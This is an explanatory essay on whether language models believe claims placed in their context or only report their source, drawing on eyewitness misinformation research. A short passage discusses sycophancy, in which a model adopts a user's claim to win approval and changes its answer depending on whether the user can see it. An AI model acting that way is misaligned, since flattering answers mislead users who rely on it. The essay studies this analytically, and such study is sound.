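# Do language models believe what their context tells them, or only track its source?

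## Repeating a claim, tracking its source and believing it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Users often give these models material such as a web page, a contract or a set of search results. Sometimes a claim in that material contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model often repeats the claim anyway. It isn't obvious whether the model then treats the claim as true or only passes on what the source contains.

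Suppose a user gives a model a document that says cakes bake at 450 °F (about 232 °C), while the model's training points to the common advice of 350 °F (about 177 °C). The user asks how hot the oven should be, and the model answers "450 °F". Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this false temperature, among other false claims, to test whether models only repeat a claim that researchers have put into them or treat it as genuine knowledge.

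The wording of an answer does little to show whether a model believes a claim or is only repeating it. A model states a fact from an earlier user message in the same fluent, unhedged tone as a fact from its training. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) treats this uniformity as a deeper problem than the confident error.

### Context, trained knowledge and conflict

The context is the text a model receives when someone uses it: instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Trained knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge, is what the model can answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, when nobody supplies a document. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes them by when the model acquires them. Parametric knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, and contextual knowledge comes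 from the text the model receives when it runs. "Knowledge" is a loose word, since what a model learned in training can be false or out of date. A model whose training ended before an election needs the context to name the winner, so relying on the context is not a fault in itself.

A conflict arises when the context and the training support incompatible answers to the same question. Researchers create conflicts on purpose, because when the two agree, it is hard to tell where an answer came from. If the document had given 350 °F, the same figure as the training, the model could have taken its answer from either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes how a text can look as if it is based on the passage when the model actually produced it from memory. A supplied claim, which is a statement that someone places in the context and that usually contradicts the training, removes most of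 this doubt. A model that answers "450 °F" almost certainly got the figure from the document, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model believes the figure or is only reporting what the document says.

The researcher also has to establish that the context conflicted with the model's own information, and one correct answer to one phrasing could be a lucky guess. *Task Matters* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting information as the model's own only if the model supports it under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. In the cake example, the model would have to stick to 350 °F whether the question is open, multiple-choice or a request to check someone else's figure.

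### Five explanations of one answer

The model may only be reporting what the document says. A question right after a passage looks like a reading-comprehension exercise, where "450 °F" is the right answer whether or not cakes should be baked at that temperature.

Or the model may be following an implied instruction. Someone who pastes a bakery's manual into a prompt and asks for a temperature presumably wants the manual's figure. Similarly, a new employee at that bakery would follow its recipe without endorsing it.

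A third possibility is that the model is playing a part. The document might read like a page from a novel, or the prompt might ask the model to speak as a particular baker. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes speaking fluently in character, as an actor does, from being committed to the character's false beliefs.

The model may also treat the document as evidence about cakes and give it more weight than what it learned in training, much as a sensible person trusts a reference book over a vague memory. In that case, the model is no longer mimicking the document.

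Finally, the model may have come to treat the claim as true, so that it uses 450 °F whenever baking temperature matters, no matter who is asking.

Trust and belief overlap, because people often come to believe things by trusting a source. But trust explains why the model followed the document over its memory in this answer, while belief concerns what the model does with the claim everywhere else. More than one of the five explanations can also apply at once. For example, a model can follow an instruction to use the document and also find the document credible.

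### Belief and acceptance

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This definition is written for people, and applying it to a model requires observable signs of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists dispositions that philosophers often cite. A person who believes a claim tends to assent to it, show surprise if it turns out false, agree to what follows from it, and rely on it in carrying out plans. Someone who believes the 450 °F figure sets the oven to it and expects a cake baked at 350 °F to come out underdone.

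In this sense, a model believes a claim when it treats the claim as true across tasks and questioners, and not only when asked what the source contains. Philosophers disagree about whether a commitment that lasts for one conversation counts as belief. Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree, which they call belief depth.

Storing or passing on information is not enough for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues this from standards of correctness. A belief is supposed to be true, and a false one is defective for that reason alone. The answer "450 °F" can be an accurate report of the document even though it would be a false belief about cakes, so we can't tell from the answer alone which standard applies.

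Acceptance falls between reporting a claim and believing it. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for some purpose without being committed to its truth. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while trying the case, although the evidence has convinced her that the client is guilty. She reasons and plans from the client's innocence and argues for it in court, but not at brunch with friends. Similarly, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that scientists calculate with Newtonian mechanics where it is a useful approximation, without thinking it true.

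Acceptance can change with the setting in a way that belief typically does not. Soter remarks that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, also ties acceptance to a context and distinguishes it from mere supposition or pretence. So a model that uses the document's figure to work out a baking schedule is doing something different from a model that voices a fictional baker, even if both stop using the figure afterwards.

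An outsider often cannot tell acceptance from belief from a single statement. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept, since they would say "guilty" in either case. Philosophers usually add that people control what they accept but not what they believe. We can analyze the cake case without deciding whether a model chooses anything, by asking whether the model uses 450 °F only for the purpose for which the prompt introduced it.

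A model might also treat a claim as true but decline to act on it when a mistake could hurt someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a person believes a ladder is stable but will not rely on it before checking, because a fall would be dangerous. So if a model refuses to use a claim in one risky task, that is weak evidence that it disbelieves the claim.

### Knowing the source

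Source-tracking means keeping a record of where a claim came from, whether or not one believes it. The idea comes from research on human memory. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that a memory typically carries no label of its origin. People infer the origin from details that come to mind, such as sounds, places or the effort of imagining, and they sometimes get it wrong. Someone may be unsure whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

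A model can draw on a document's wording while the document remains in the context, but it no longer has the source document when it recalls a claim from training. In both cases, the model's record of where a claim came from is separate from its grasp of the content, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate the two separately.

Memory research also describes knowing use, which means giving a suggested detail as an answer while aware that it came from the suggestion. Suppose a witness never saw a knife at the scene but heard about one later, and mentions it when a police officer asks what the suspect was carrying. If the witness remembers hearing about the knife, this is knowing use. The witness may be sure that there was a knife, or may doubt it and only want to give the officer an answer, so knowing use does not establish whether the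 speaker believes the detail.

A person can repeat a claim with or without knowing where it came from, and with or without believing it. All four combinations occur in everyday life.

| | **Takes the claim as true** | **Does not take the claim as true** |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the source** | A traveller reads a departure time on the station board and plans the morning around it. | A reader remembers which tabloid ran the story about a space alien invasion, and dismisses it. |
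| **Does not know the source** | An adult is certain that Paris is the capital of France and has no idea where they learned it. | Someone has heard somewhere that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and thinks it nonsense. |

The cake answer could fall in any of the four cells. A model could attribute 450 °F to the document and then either rely on it for every later question about baking or discard it as soon as the topic changes. In a long conversation, it could also lose track of the source but keep the figure, either treating it as true or completing the phrase without relying on it.

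So it is possible to know a claim's source and also believe the claim. A model's ability to point to the document from which it took 450 °F is not evidence that it disbelieves the figure, just as the traveller's memory of the station board does not show doubt about the train. Forgetting a source is not evidence of belief either. Johnson and Mitchell mention people who forget where they heard a joke and tell it to the person they heard it from, and nobody supposes that these people think the events in the joke happened.

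Tracking a claim's source and believing the claim are related in practice, because the source affects how much credit the claim deserves. A story about an alien invasion deserves less credit in a tabloid than in a news magazine. A person or model that forgets the source loses one reason to discount the story.

### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations all predict the answer "450 °F", but their predictions differ when the question or the task changes. A researcher can ask how hot the oven really needs to be instead of what the document contains, or set a task in which the temperature matters though nobody asks about it. For such tasks, Slocum and colleagues suggest writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner.

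Prompts can also vary the source of a claim. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), some prompts attribute a false claim to Encyclopaedia Britannica, and others attribute one to an anonymous Reddit post.

| **Explanation of "450 °F"** | **The question asks for the real temperature** | **The task needs a temperature but does not refer to the document** | **The source becomes less credible** |
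|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the document | 350 °F | 350 °F | No change, since the report is still accurate |
| Obeying an implied instruction | 350 °F, if the new question cancels the instruction | 450 °F only as far as the instruction seems to reach | Little change, unless the label reads as a hint to be sceptical |
| Playing a part | 450 °F in character, 350 °F outside the role | 450 °F only for work done in character | No change, if the character would believe it anyway |
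| Trusting the document over memory | 450 °F | 450 °F while the document still seems relevant and reliable | A shift back towards 350 °F |
| Treating the claim as true | 450 °F | 450 °F, whoever sets the task | A shift only if the claim still depends on that source |

These predictions are hard to test cleanly. If the prompt says "ignore the document and answer from your own knowledge", a model that trusted the document completely could still answer "350 °F" because it was following that instruction. Changing the source causes a similar problem. A user who mentions that a claim comes from an anonymous post may be signalling that the claim is suspect, and a model that only follows cues would then drop it without weighing any evidence.

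When the claim comes from the user, obedience can also be a form of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) distinguishes the user's role as the source of the claim from their role as the audience for the answer. If the model is updating on information, the same claim should influence it about as much when it comes from someone else who is equally credible. If the model is seeking the user's approval, its answer should change when the user can no longer see it. A test that varies only the source can't show whether the audience affects the answer.

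Challenging a claim seems to be the most direct test of whether a model believes it, but the result is easy to misread. Soter counts responsiveness to evidence among the marks of belief, so a model that abandons 450 °F after hearing a good argument may have believed it until then. A model that keeps defending the claim may not believe it, since an actor told to stay in character would do the same. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which the current answer shows, from its weight, which appears only when new evidence arrives. A challenge can reveal this weight. A cook who has read one leaflet and a cook who has baked at 450 °F for twenty years give the same answer today, but a single contrary recipe should change the first cook's view much more.

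## Experiments on people: does misleading information change memory or only the answer?

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with witnesses. Someone who sees a crime and then hears a false detail about it often reports the detail as if they had seen it. They may have forgotten what they saw, or never noticed it. They may also remember it but assume that the other account is more reliable. The testimony is the same in each case, and in the 1980s psychologists disagreed sharply about how to tell the cases apart.

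### The three-stage experiment

The standard experiment has three stages. Participants first watch an event, usually as a series of slides. They then read an account of the event or answer questions about it, and this material contains a false detail for misled participants. Finally, everyone takes a memory test on what the slides showed. Control participants read something neutral, such as "a tool", where misled participants read "a screwdriver", so a difference in their scores on that item should come from the false detail.

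In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian, across five experiments and a pilot study. In one series, a red car approached an intersection with a stop sign for half the participants and a yield sign for the rest. Some participants later received information that named the wrong sign. Misled participants answered less accurately, both on yes-or-no questions and when choosing between two alternatives.

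People report an event less accurately after reading or hearing misleading details about it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *Misinformation and Memory* (Loftus and Hoffman, 1989) lists experiments from six countries that found it. The entry *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records that Wiechert and colleagues successfully repeated the 1978 study in 2025.

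Loftus's group took the effect as evidence of memory impairment, in which the misleading detail either overwrites the original memory or leaves it intact but blocks access to it. A simpler possibility was that participants were giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, report that one of the 1978 experiments tested for this and could clearly identify only 12% of misled participants as doing it.

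### A test without the suggested answer

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, agreed that misleading accounts change people's answers, but they found no evidence of a change in memory. Their slides showed a maintenance man who comes to an office to repair a chair and steals $20 and a calculator. He carries a hammer, a screwdriver or a wrench, depending on the participant. They varied the tool so that a popular guess could not favour one condition over the other.

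Some participants saw a hammer in the slides and then read an account that mentioned a screwdriver. In the original test, which followed the procedure of Loftus's group, they chose between "hammer" and "screwdriver". In the modified test, they chose between "hammer" and "wrench", which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account. If the account had damaged their memory of the hammer, more of them would have had to guess, and they should have done worse than the control group even without "screwdriver" as an option.

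On the original test, control participants were right 72% of the time and misled participants 37%. On the modified test, control participants averaged about 75% and misled participants about 72% over six experiments, and the difference was not significant in any of them.

Misleading information can greatly lower scores on the original test without making anyone forget anything. Suppose that 100 people in a control group see the hammer, but only 40 remember it by the time of the test. The other 60 guess, and half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70. In a misled group of the same size, 40 people also remember the hammer. Of the 60 who don't, 30 recall the screwdriver from the account and choose it, and the other 30 guess, which adds 15 correct answers. Of the 40 who do remember the hammer, 10 trust the account over their own memory and choose the screwdriver too. The misled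 group therefore scores only 30 + 15 = 45, although the same number of people remember the hammer in both groups.

| **Correct answers per 100 people** | **Control, either test** | **Misled, original test** | **Misled, modified test** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who remember the hammer | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 who remember only the account's screwdriver (in the control group, they remember no tool) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
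| 30 who remember no tool | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **70** | **45** | **70** |

On the modified test, nobody can choose the screwdriver. The 10 who deferred to the account now pick the hammer, which they remember, and the 30 who recalled only the screwdriver have to guess. The score goes back up to 70. This is close to the pattern McCloskey and Zaragoza found.

These people have lost no memory, but they may still believe the account. Someone who never noticed the tool and then reads about a screwdriver has no reason to doubt it, and may sincerely think the man had one. The 10 who overrule their own memory may think so too, or may only be going along with the experimenter. The modified test measures only whether the account damaged people's memory, not whether they believe it.

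### Whether the modified test could miss a loss

In their 1985 reply, Loftus and colleagues accepted that a wrong answer on the original test can have several causes. They defended that test as a way to find out whether people adopt a suggestion, and objected that the modified test was not sensitive enough to rule out a small loss of memory.

Suppose the account erases 10 of the 40 memories of the hammer among the same 100 people. On the modified test, 30 people answer from memory and 35 of the other 70 guess right, for a score of 65. Losing a quarter of the memories therefore lowers the score by only five points, from 70. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, list the scores from McCloskey and Zaragoza's six experiments. Misled participants scored five to seven points lower than controls in four experiments and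 two to four points higher in the other two. So "no significant difference" was compatible with a loss of about this size.

Loftus and colleagues proposed a test meant to reduce the benefit of guessing. Participants spread 100 points over four tools. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 and the others 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. Benzing tried this test in a 1985 honours thesis at the University of Washington. Misled participants did worse than controls even when the suggested tool was not the alternative being tested, but the effect was much smaller than with the original procedure. Loftus and colleagues concluded that a substantial part of the usual effect comes from people who never took in the original detail, as McCloskey and Zaragoza had argued.

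Loftus and colleagues also worried that a choice between a hammer and a wrench can't reveal a memory that mixes two sources. In earlier experiments by Loftus, participants saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When they picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips, some chose blue and others a bluish green. The true green was also on the wheel, so the bluish-green choices suggest that the two colours had blended in memory. But these participants may have remembered both colours and deliberately chosen one in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people held to their blended answers with such conviction, but conviction is weak evidence of how people arrived at an answer. It is also easier to imagine a blend of two colours than a blend of two tools.

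Response times also hinted that accuracy scores might miss an effect of misleading information. Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) found that misled participants did as well as controls on McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test but took longer to choose the original item. The misleading account may have made the original memory harder to retrieve but still accessible, in which case accuracy on the test would not fall.

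### Asking about each item separately

You can get the modified test right either by remembering the hammer or by being sure that you never saw a wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, therefore asked about each item separately. They showed McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides to 72 Stanford undergraduates, using a soft-drink can and a magazine as the critical items. Each student read a false detail about one of these and a neutral phrase about the other, then marked 32 statements as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer.

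For a student who saw a Coke can and read about a 7-Up can, the three critical statements concerned Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist. The students accepted them at these rates, averaged over all the versions:

| **Statement names** | **Control** | **Misled** |
|---|---|---|
| The item in the slides (Coke) | 65% | 43% |
| The item in the misleading account (7-Up) | 24% (new to this group) | 62% |
| An item that appeared nowhere (Sunkist) | 24% | 24% |

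Misled students were more likely to say they had seen the can from the account than the one from the slides. They were exactly as good as the control group at rejecting a brand that appeared in neither. Tversky and Tuchin concluded that the account had affected memory for the original item, and that the modified test did not detect this because people can pass it by knowing they did not see the new item.

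McCloskey and Zaragoza had an answer, which they gave Tversky and Tuchin in 1987, before publication. A student who remembers only the 7-Up can, and assumes that there was one can on the desk, will reason that it wasn't Coke. A control student who doesn't remember the can can't rule out Coke this way, and will sometimes guess "yes". In the example with 100 people, 70 of the control group would say "yes" to the hammer: 40 from memory and half of the other 60 by guessing. In the misled group, the 30 who recall the screwdriver would all say "no", so the number saying "yes" would fall by 15 to 55 (40 from memory and half of the other 30 by guessing), even though nobody had lost their memory of the hammer.

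Tversky and Tuchin replied that the office was cluttered and could easily have held two cans. Of the misled students, 19% said "yes" to both the original item and the suggested one, so at least some did not assume that one ruled out the other.

A student who reasons "it was 7-Up, so it wasn't Coke" should reject Sunkist, the new item, for the same reason. In the example, correct rejections of the wrench would rise from 70 to 85, matching the 15-point fall in acceptance of the hammer. But Tversky and Tuchin's students accepted the original item 22 points less often and rejected the new one no more often, so this reasoning can't be the main cause of the drop. Deference could still be the main cause, because a student who remembers the Coke but trusts the account over their own memory would have rejected Sunkist anyway.

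Belli (1989) asked each participant one question about an item, either the original or a new one. Misled participants accepted the original less often than controls, but were better at rejecting the new one. From his second experiment, Belli estimated how often correct answers about the original item came from actually remembering it. Loftus and Hoffman report his estimates as 32.6% for controls and 26% for misled participants, a relative drop of about a fifth. Belli concluded that misleading information interferes with memory to some extent, but declined to say whether it damages the memory or causes confusion about its source.

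Zaragoza and McCloskey replied to Belli and to Tversky and Tuchin in the same issue of the journal. They still maintained that nobody had shown that misleading accounts impair memory.

### Memories that the account creates

Loftus and Hoffman found the argument about damage too narrow. They describe a man named Mike, who watches a thief take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him it was a screwdriver, and Mike then tells the police he saw a screwdriver. He could give that answer for any of four reasons. He may have missed the hammer and be repeating what Maria told him. He may remember both tools and trust Maria more than himself. He may have noticed nothing and be guessing. Or Maria's remark may have altered or blocked his memory of the hammer.

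Guessing is the least likely of these explanations in a typical experiment. People who are guessing tend to be slow and unsure, but Tversky and Tuchin's misled students rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 when they wrongly accepted the suggested item, almost as high as the control group's 3.8 for correctly accepting the original. In a 1987 study that Loftus and Hoffman describe, misled participants answered fastest when they chose the suggested item.

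The mixture of causes also depends on timing. If months pass between Maria's remark and the interview, Mike may well have forgotten both tools and be guessing. If the months pass before Maria speaks, her remark is recent but his memory of the hammer has faded, so he will probably answer "screwdriver" because she said it. We can therefore infer little from one experiment's adoption rate about why people adopt a suggestion under other conditions.

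Loftus and Hoffman conceded to McCloskey and Zaragoza that many people accept a suggestion because they have no original memory for it to damage, but disagreed that this makes the effect uninteresting. If Mike never noticed the hammer and now seems to remember seeing a screwdriver, Maria's remark has given him a new memory, and he is wrong about where it came from. On this view, psychologists should study how people come to hold such memories, whether or not an older one survives.

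### The evidence in 1994

Payne and colleagues pooled the results of the modified test. They found 48 comparisons in 13 articles and chapters and set aside four in which nearly everyone answered correctly. Only 14 of the remaining 44 showed a significant effect on their own, which explains why the literature looked inconsistent. Taken together, misled participants were right 71.7% of the time and controls 75.8%, a difference too consistent to be due to chance.

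If people either remember an item or guess, as in the example above, a gap of 4.1 points on a test with two alternatives reflects a memory loss about twice as large, because people who don't remember still guess correctly half the time. On that assumption, about 52 in 100 would have remembered the original item in the control condition and 43 in the misled condition. Roughly one memory in six would have become unavailable, close to Belli's estimate of a fifth. The average combines very different experiments, so the real figure in any one of them could be much larger or close to zero.

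The effect was larger in experiments where control participants remembered more (a correlation of 0.54), as you would expect, since a misleading account can't damage a memory that nobody has. The correlation may also be partly an artefact, because a control score that is high by chance widens the gap between control and misled participants. Payne and colleagues point out that chance would produce large gaps in both directions, but very few experiments found misled participants doing much better than controls. That is good evidence for an effect on average, but not that the effect grows with better memory. The effect was also larger when the test came at least a day after the slides rather than in the same session, but control participants scored higher in the delayed tests too, so the delay itself may not be the cause.

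When a test made people choose between the slides and the account, they could still defer to the account even if they remembered the slides. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, warned participants that the account contained errors and told them to write down both details if they remembered two. Someone who trusted the account could then report its screwdriver without leaving out the hammer from the slides.

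In the first experiment, 72 students recalled 47.2% of the original details in the control condition and 36.8% in the misled condition. Guessing explained some of this gap. Another 36 people followed the same procedure, but their slides left out the critical items. Their guesses matched the original details 7.8% of the time in the control condition and 2.8% in the misled condition. People guessed more in the control condition, presumably because the account had not given them an answer to write down. In a second experiment, which did not encourage guessing, 77 high-school students recalled 16% of the details in the control condition and 10% in the misled condition.

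The third experiment measured guessing. Each of 288 students saw slides from which half of the critical items were missing, so the experimenters could compare recall with guessing in every condition. When the items were present, students recalled roughly 35% of them if the account was neutral or didn't mention them, and roughly 25% if it was misleading. Students also reported about 7% of the missing items, whichever type of account they were given. The strictest statistical test, of whether misleading accounts reduced recall more than they reduced guessing, was significant across items but not across participants. The result is solid but not overwhelming, and it is hard to explain by guessing or deference.

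### What remained agreed

Both sides of this dispute accepted the misinformation effect itself, and a review by Loftus et al. (2025) still treats it as showing how malleable memory is. They also came to agree that a wrong answer on the original test doesn't show that a memory is lost, since people who never noticed a detail, or who trust the account more than their own memory, give the same answer. By 1994 there was good evidence that some memories do become harder to retrieve, but this loss is much smaller than the drop in accuracy on the original test suggests, and it doesn't appear under all conditions.

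The experiments could not settle whether participants had lost the missing memories or just couldn't retrieve them. In 1985, Loftus and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever rule out an intact memory that the person cannot retrieve. A language model's weights do not change while it reads a document, so the document can't erase what the model learned in training. But it could still keep the model from using that knowledge, just as the account may have kept some participants from recalling the hammer.

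## Experiments on people: source tests, warnings and the knowing use of suggestions

In the dispute over memory impairment, experimenters mostly asked people what the slides had shown and rarely asked how they knew. A participant who answers "screwdriver" may remember that the tool comes from the written account, or may remember seeing it in the man's hand. From the late 1980s, psychologists tried to tell these cases apart by asking people for the source of each detail, telling them not to use the account, or warning them that it might contain mistakes.

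### How people work out where a memory came from

Much of this work draws on the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in a 1993 review, *Source Monitoring*. According to the framework, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people have to infer it from the qualities of what comes to mind. Memories of things people saw tend to contain more detail about colour, shape and position than memories of things they imagined, which tend to contain more of the thinking that produced them.

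So a participant who recalls a hammer with a wooden handle, lying to the left of a toolbox, will probably attribute it to the slides. If only the word "screwdriver" comes to mind, the account is the more likely source. But the inference fails when a memory has the qualities of a different source. A reader who vividly pictures the repairman's screwdriver may later recall its colour and shape and take these as signs of having seen it. *And that's the way it was?*, a thesis on eyewitness accuracy, reports a result that fits this idea. People with strong visual imagery remembered the original picture better than other participants but were also more vulnerable to misleading suggestions.

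People also adjust how much evidence they demand. A vague sense of familiarity is enough for someone retelling a story to friends, while a witness under oath may search for more details and check them against what else they know. The framework therefore predicts that people can attribute the same memory to different sources depending on how an experimenter asks about it.

### Asking for the source

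In *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed participants a picture and then gave them a description of it to read. For some participants, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. On a yes-or-no test of what had been in the picture, these misled participants often said "yes" to objects they had only read about. Other participants had the same picture and text but a different test, in which they chose whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither. In this group, the misinformation effect disappeared.

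In principle, the two tests should give the same result, because someone who knows that an object appeared only in the text should say "no" when asked if it was in the picture. Lindsay and Johnson proposed that the results differed because people taking a yes-or-no test may accept anything that feels familiar, while a list of sources prompts them to think about why it feels familiar. Many misled participants therefore had the information they needed to reject the suggestion, but the usual yes-or-no test gave them little reason to use it.

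Zaragoza and Koshmider (1989) reached a similar conclusion in *Misled Subjects May Know More Than Their Performance Implies*. They let participants say whether they remembered seeing a detail, had read it, or merely believed it. When participants had these options, the misleading account had little or no effect on what they claimed to remember seeing. A participant who never noticed the tool could say that the man probably had a screwdriver without claiming to have seen one.

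Researchers now often combine the two kinds of test. Martínez, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2024), in *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, showed 170 people photographs of two thefts. A day later, the participants read sentences about the thefts, some of them false. In one version, a photograph showed a man opening a car door with a credit card, but the sentence said he used a clothes hanger. After a break of 10 to 15 minutes, participants answered questions about the photographs, choosing between the original detail, the false one and a new one. They then returned to the questions about the altered details and said which source they had used for each answer.

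Martínez and colleagues count a choice of the false detail as a "robust" false memory only if the participant goes on to claim that it was in the photographs. The four possible replies reveal different things about someone who has just answered "hanger":

| **Reply about the source** | **Robust false memory?** | **What the reply suggests** |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw it in the pictures only" | Yes | The participant has mistaken the suggestion for something they saw |
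| "I both saw it in the pictures and read it in the sentences" | Yes | The participant knows the sentences mentioned it, but wrongly thinks the photographs showed it too |
| "I read it in the sentences only" | No | The participant knows where the detail came from and gave it anyway |
| "I guessed" | No | The participant claims no memory of either source |

The "sentences only" reply is odd, because participants were told to answer from the photographs. Someone who gives it may have ignored that instruction, or may not have remembered the photograph and used the sentence as the best available evidence. They may also have worked out the source only when asked about it in the second test. People use a suggestion knowingly only if they are aware of its source when they answer, and a later question can't establish that.

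### When people still say they saw it

In *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory*, Zaragoza and Lane (1994) showed that a source test does not always remove the effect. Over five experiments, misled participants claimed to remember seeing details that appeared only in the later material, even when the test asked where each detail came from. They made this mistake more often when the false details were embedded in questions about the event than in a narrative. The source-monitoring framework offers the explanation that, to answer a question such as "Where did he put the screwdriver?", a witness has to call up the scene and may picture the screwdriver in it. The resulting memory is much harder to tell apart from a memory of the slides.

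How often people misattribute a source also depends on how the question is asked (Dodson and Johnson, 1993). Source tests can differ in how many options they offer and in whether they mention the misleading text. For a participant who has forgotten that there was a text, the option "I read it" is a strong reminder. A low error rate on such a test shows that people can identify the source with this help, but not that they were thinking about the source when they answered an earlier question without it.

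Lindsay and Johnson had given participants the misleading text straight after the picture. *And that's the way it was?* reports a repeat of their experiment with a one-week delay, in which the source test still prevented the suggestion effect. The assumption was that after the delay even people who took the source test would be open to suggestion, since the qualities that distinguish a seen object from one in a text fade with time.

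Over a longer period, people do seem to lose the connection between a claim and its source. In *Memory Suggestibility as an Example of the Sleeper Effect*, Underwood and Pezdek (1998) attributed a misleading account to an author with either high or low credibility. The less credible account misled fewer people shortly afterwards, but after a month the two were about equally misleading. Participants had presumably discounted the poor source at first, then later remembered what it said but not why they had doubted it. A week may be too short for this to happen, or a source test may prompt people to make a distinction they no longer make by themselves. Because the two studies used different tests, we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

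### Telling people that the account is wrong

A source test relies on what people say about their own memories. Lindsay (1990) avoided this in *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details* by warning participants before the memory test. He truthfully told them that whatever the account said about the tested details was wrong, and instructed them not to report it. Someone who remembered reading about a screwdriver in the account would therefore leave it out, even if they had believed the account until then. Anyone who still answered "screwdriver" had probably failed to recognise that it came from the account.

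Psychologists call this an opposition test because knowing the source and being influenced by the suggestion push the answer in opposite directions. On an ordinary test, both lead people to answer "screwdriver". Under Lindsay's instruction, knowing the source leads people to avoid "screwdriver", so those who still report it are using the suggestion without knowing it.

Lindsay also varied how easily people could tell the slides from the account. In the difficult condition, participants received the account shortly after the slides, in similar surroundings, and took the test two days later. In the easy condition, they received the account two days after the slides, in different circumstances and just before the test. They reported the suggested details no more often than a control group did in the easy condition. In the difficult condition, participants often reported these details as things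 they had seen, despite the instruction.

So whether people use suggestions unknowingly depends heavily on the circumstances in which they learn them. The easy condition also bears on the dispute over memory impairment, because participants recalled fewer of the original details when the account had contradicted them, even though they were not reporting details from the account and had no reason to defer to it. Belli and colleagues later measured such a loss with a different procedure.

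An opposition test can miss some unknowing use of suggestions. A cautious person who half remembers a screwdriver, but can't say from where, may leave it out to be safe, even though they might have reported it without hesitation in another experiment. A participant who remembers nothing may also guess "screwdriver" by chance, so the comparison with a control group matters.

### Estimating two influences from two instructions

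Jacoby (1991), in *A Process Dissociation Framework*, turned the logic of opposition into a pair of equations. The method needs two instructions. Under the inclusion instruction, people may report a detail whatever its source. Under the exclusion instruction, they must leave out anything they remember from the account. Let R be the probability that a person recollects that the account mentioned the screwdriver, and A the probability that "screwdriver" comes to mind as an answer automatically, without such a recollection. The probabilities of reporting it are then:

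Inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

Exclusion = A(1 − R)

Under the inclusion instruction, a person answers "screwdriver" if they recollect reading it or if it comes to mind without recollection. Under the exclusion instruction, people who recollect reading it leave it out, so any "screwdriver" answers come from the automatic influence alone. Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives R, and dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − R gives A.

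Suppose people report the screwdriver 70% of the time under inclusion and 20% under exclusion. Then R = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and A = 0.20 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. In a group of 100, 50 people recollect that the account mentioned a screwdriver, and 20 of the other 50 give it as their answer without knowing where it came from.

The figure of 0.40 rests on an assumption. The experiment shows that the automatic influence reached 20 of the 50 people who did not recollect the source. It can't show how many of the 50 who did recollect it would have thought of the screwdriver anyway, because their recollection decided the answer. Jacoby's equations assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, so that the same 40% applies to both halves of the group. Other assumptions fit the two observed rates equally well:

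| **Assumed relation between recollection and automatic influence** | **Recollecting people also open to the automatic influence** | **R** | **A** |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| They are independent | 20 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Recollection occurs only where the automatic influence is also present | 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Joordens and Merikle (1993) defended the last of these assumptions in *Independence or Redundancy?*, arguing that conscious memory may always build on unconscious influences. Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, argued that the two are correlated in practice and that this distorts the estimates. For example, if the account describes the screwdriver in a striking phrase, readers are more likely both to recollect the phrase and to find the word coming to mind. The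 true value of A would then be above 0.40.

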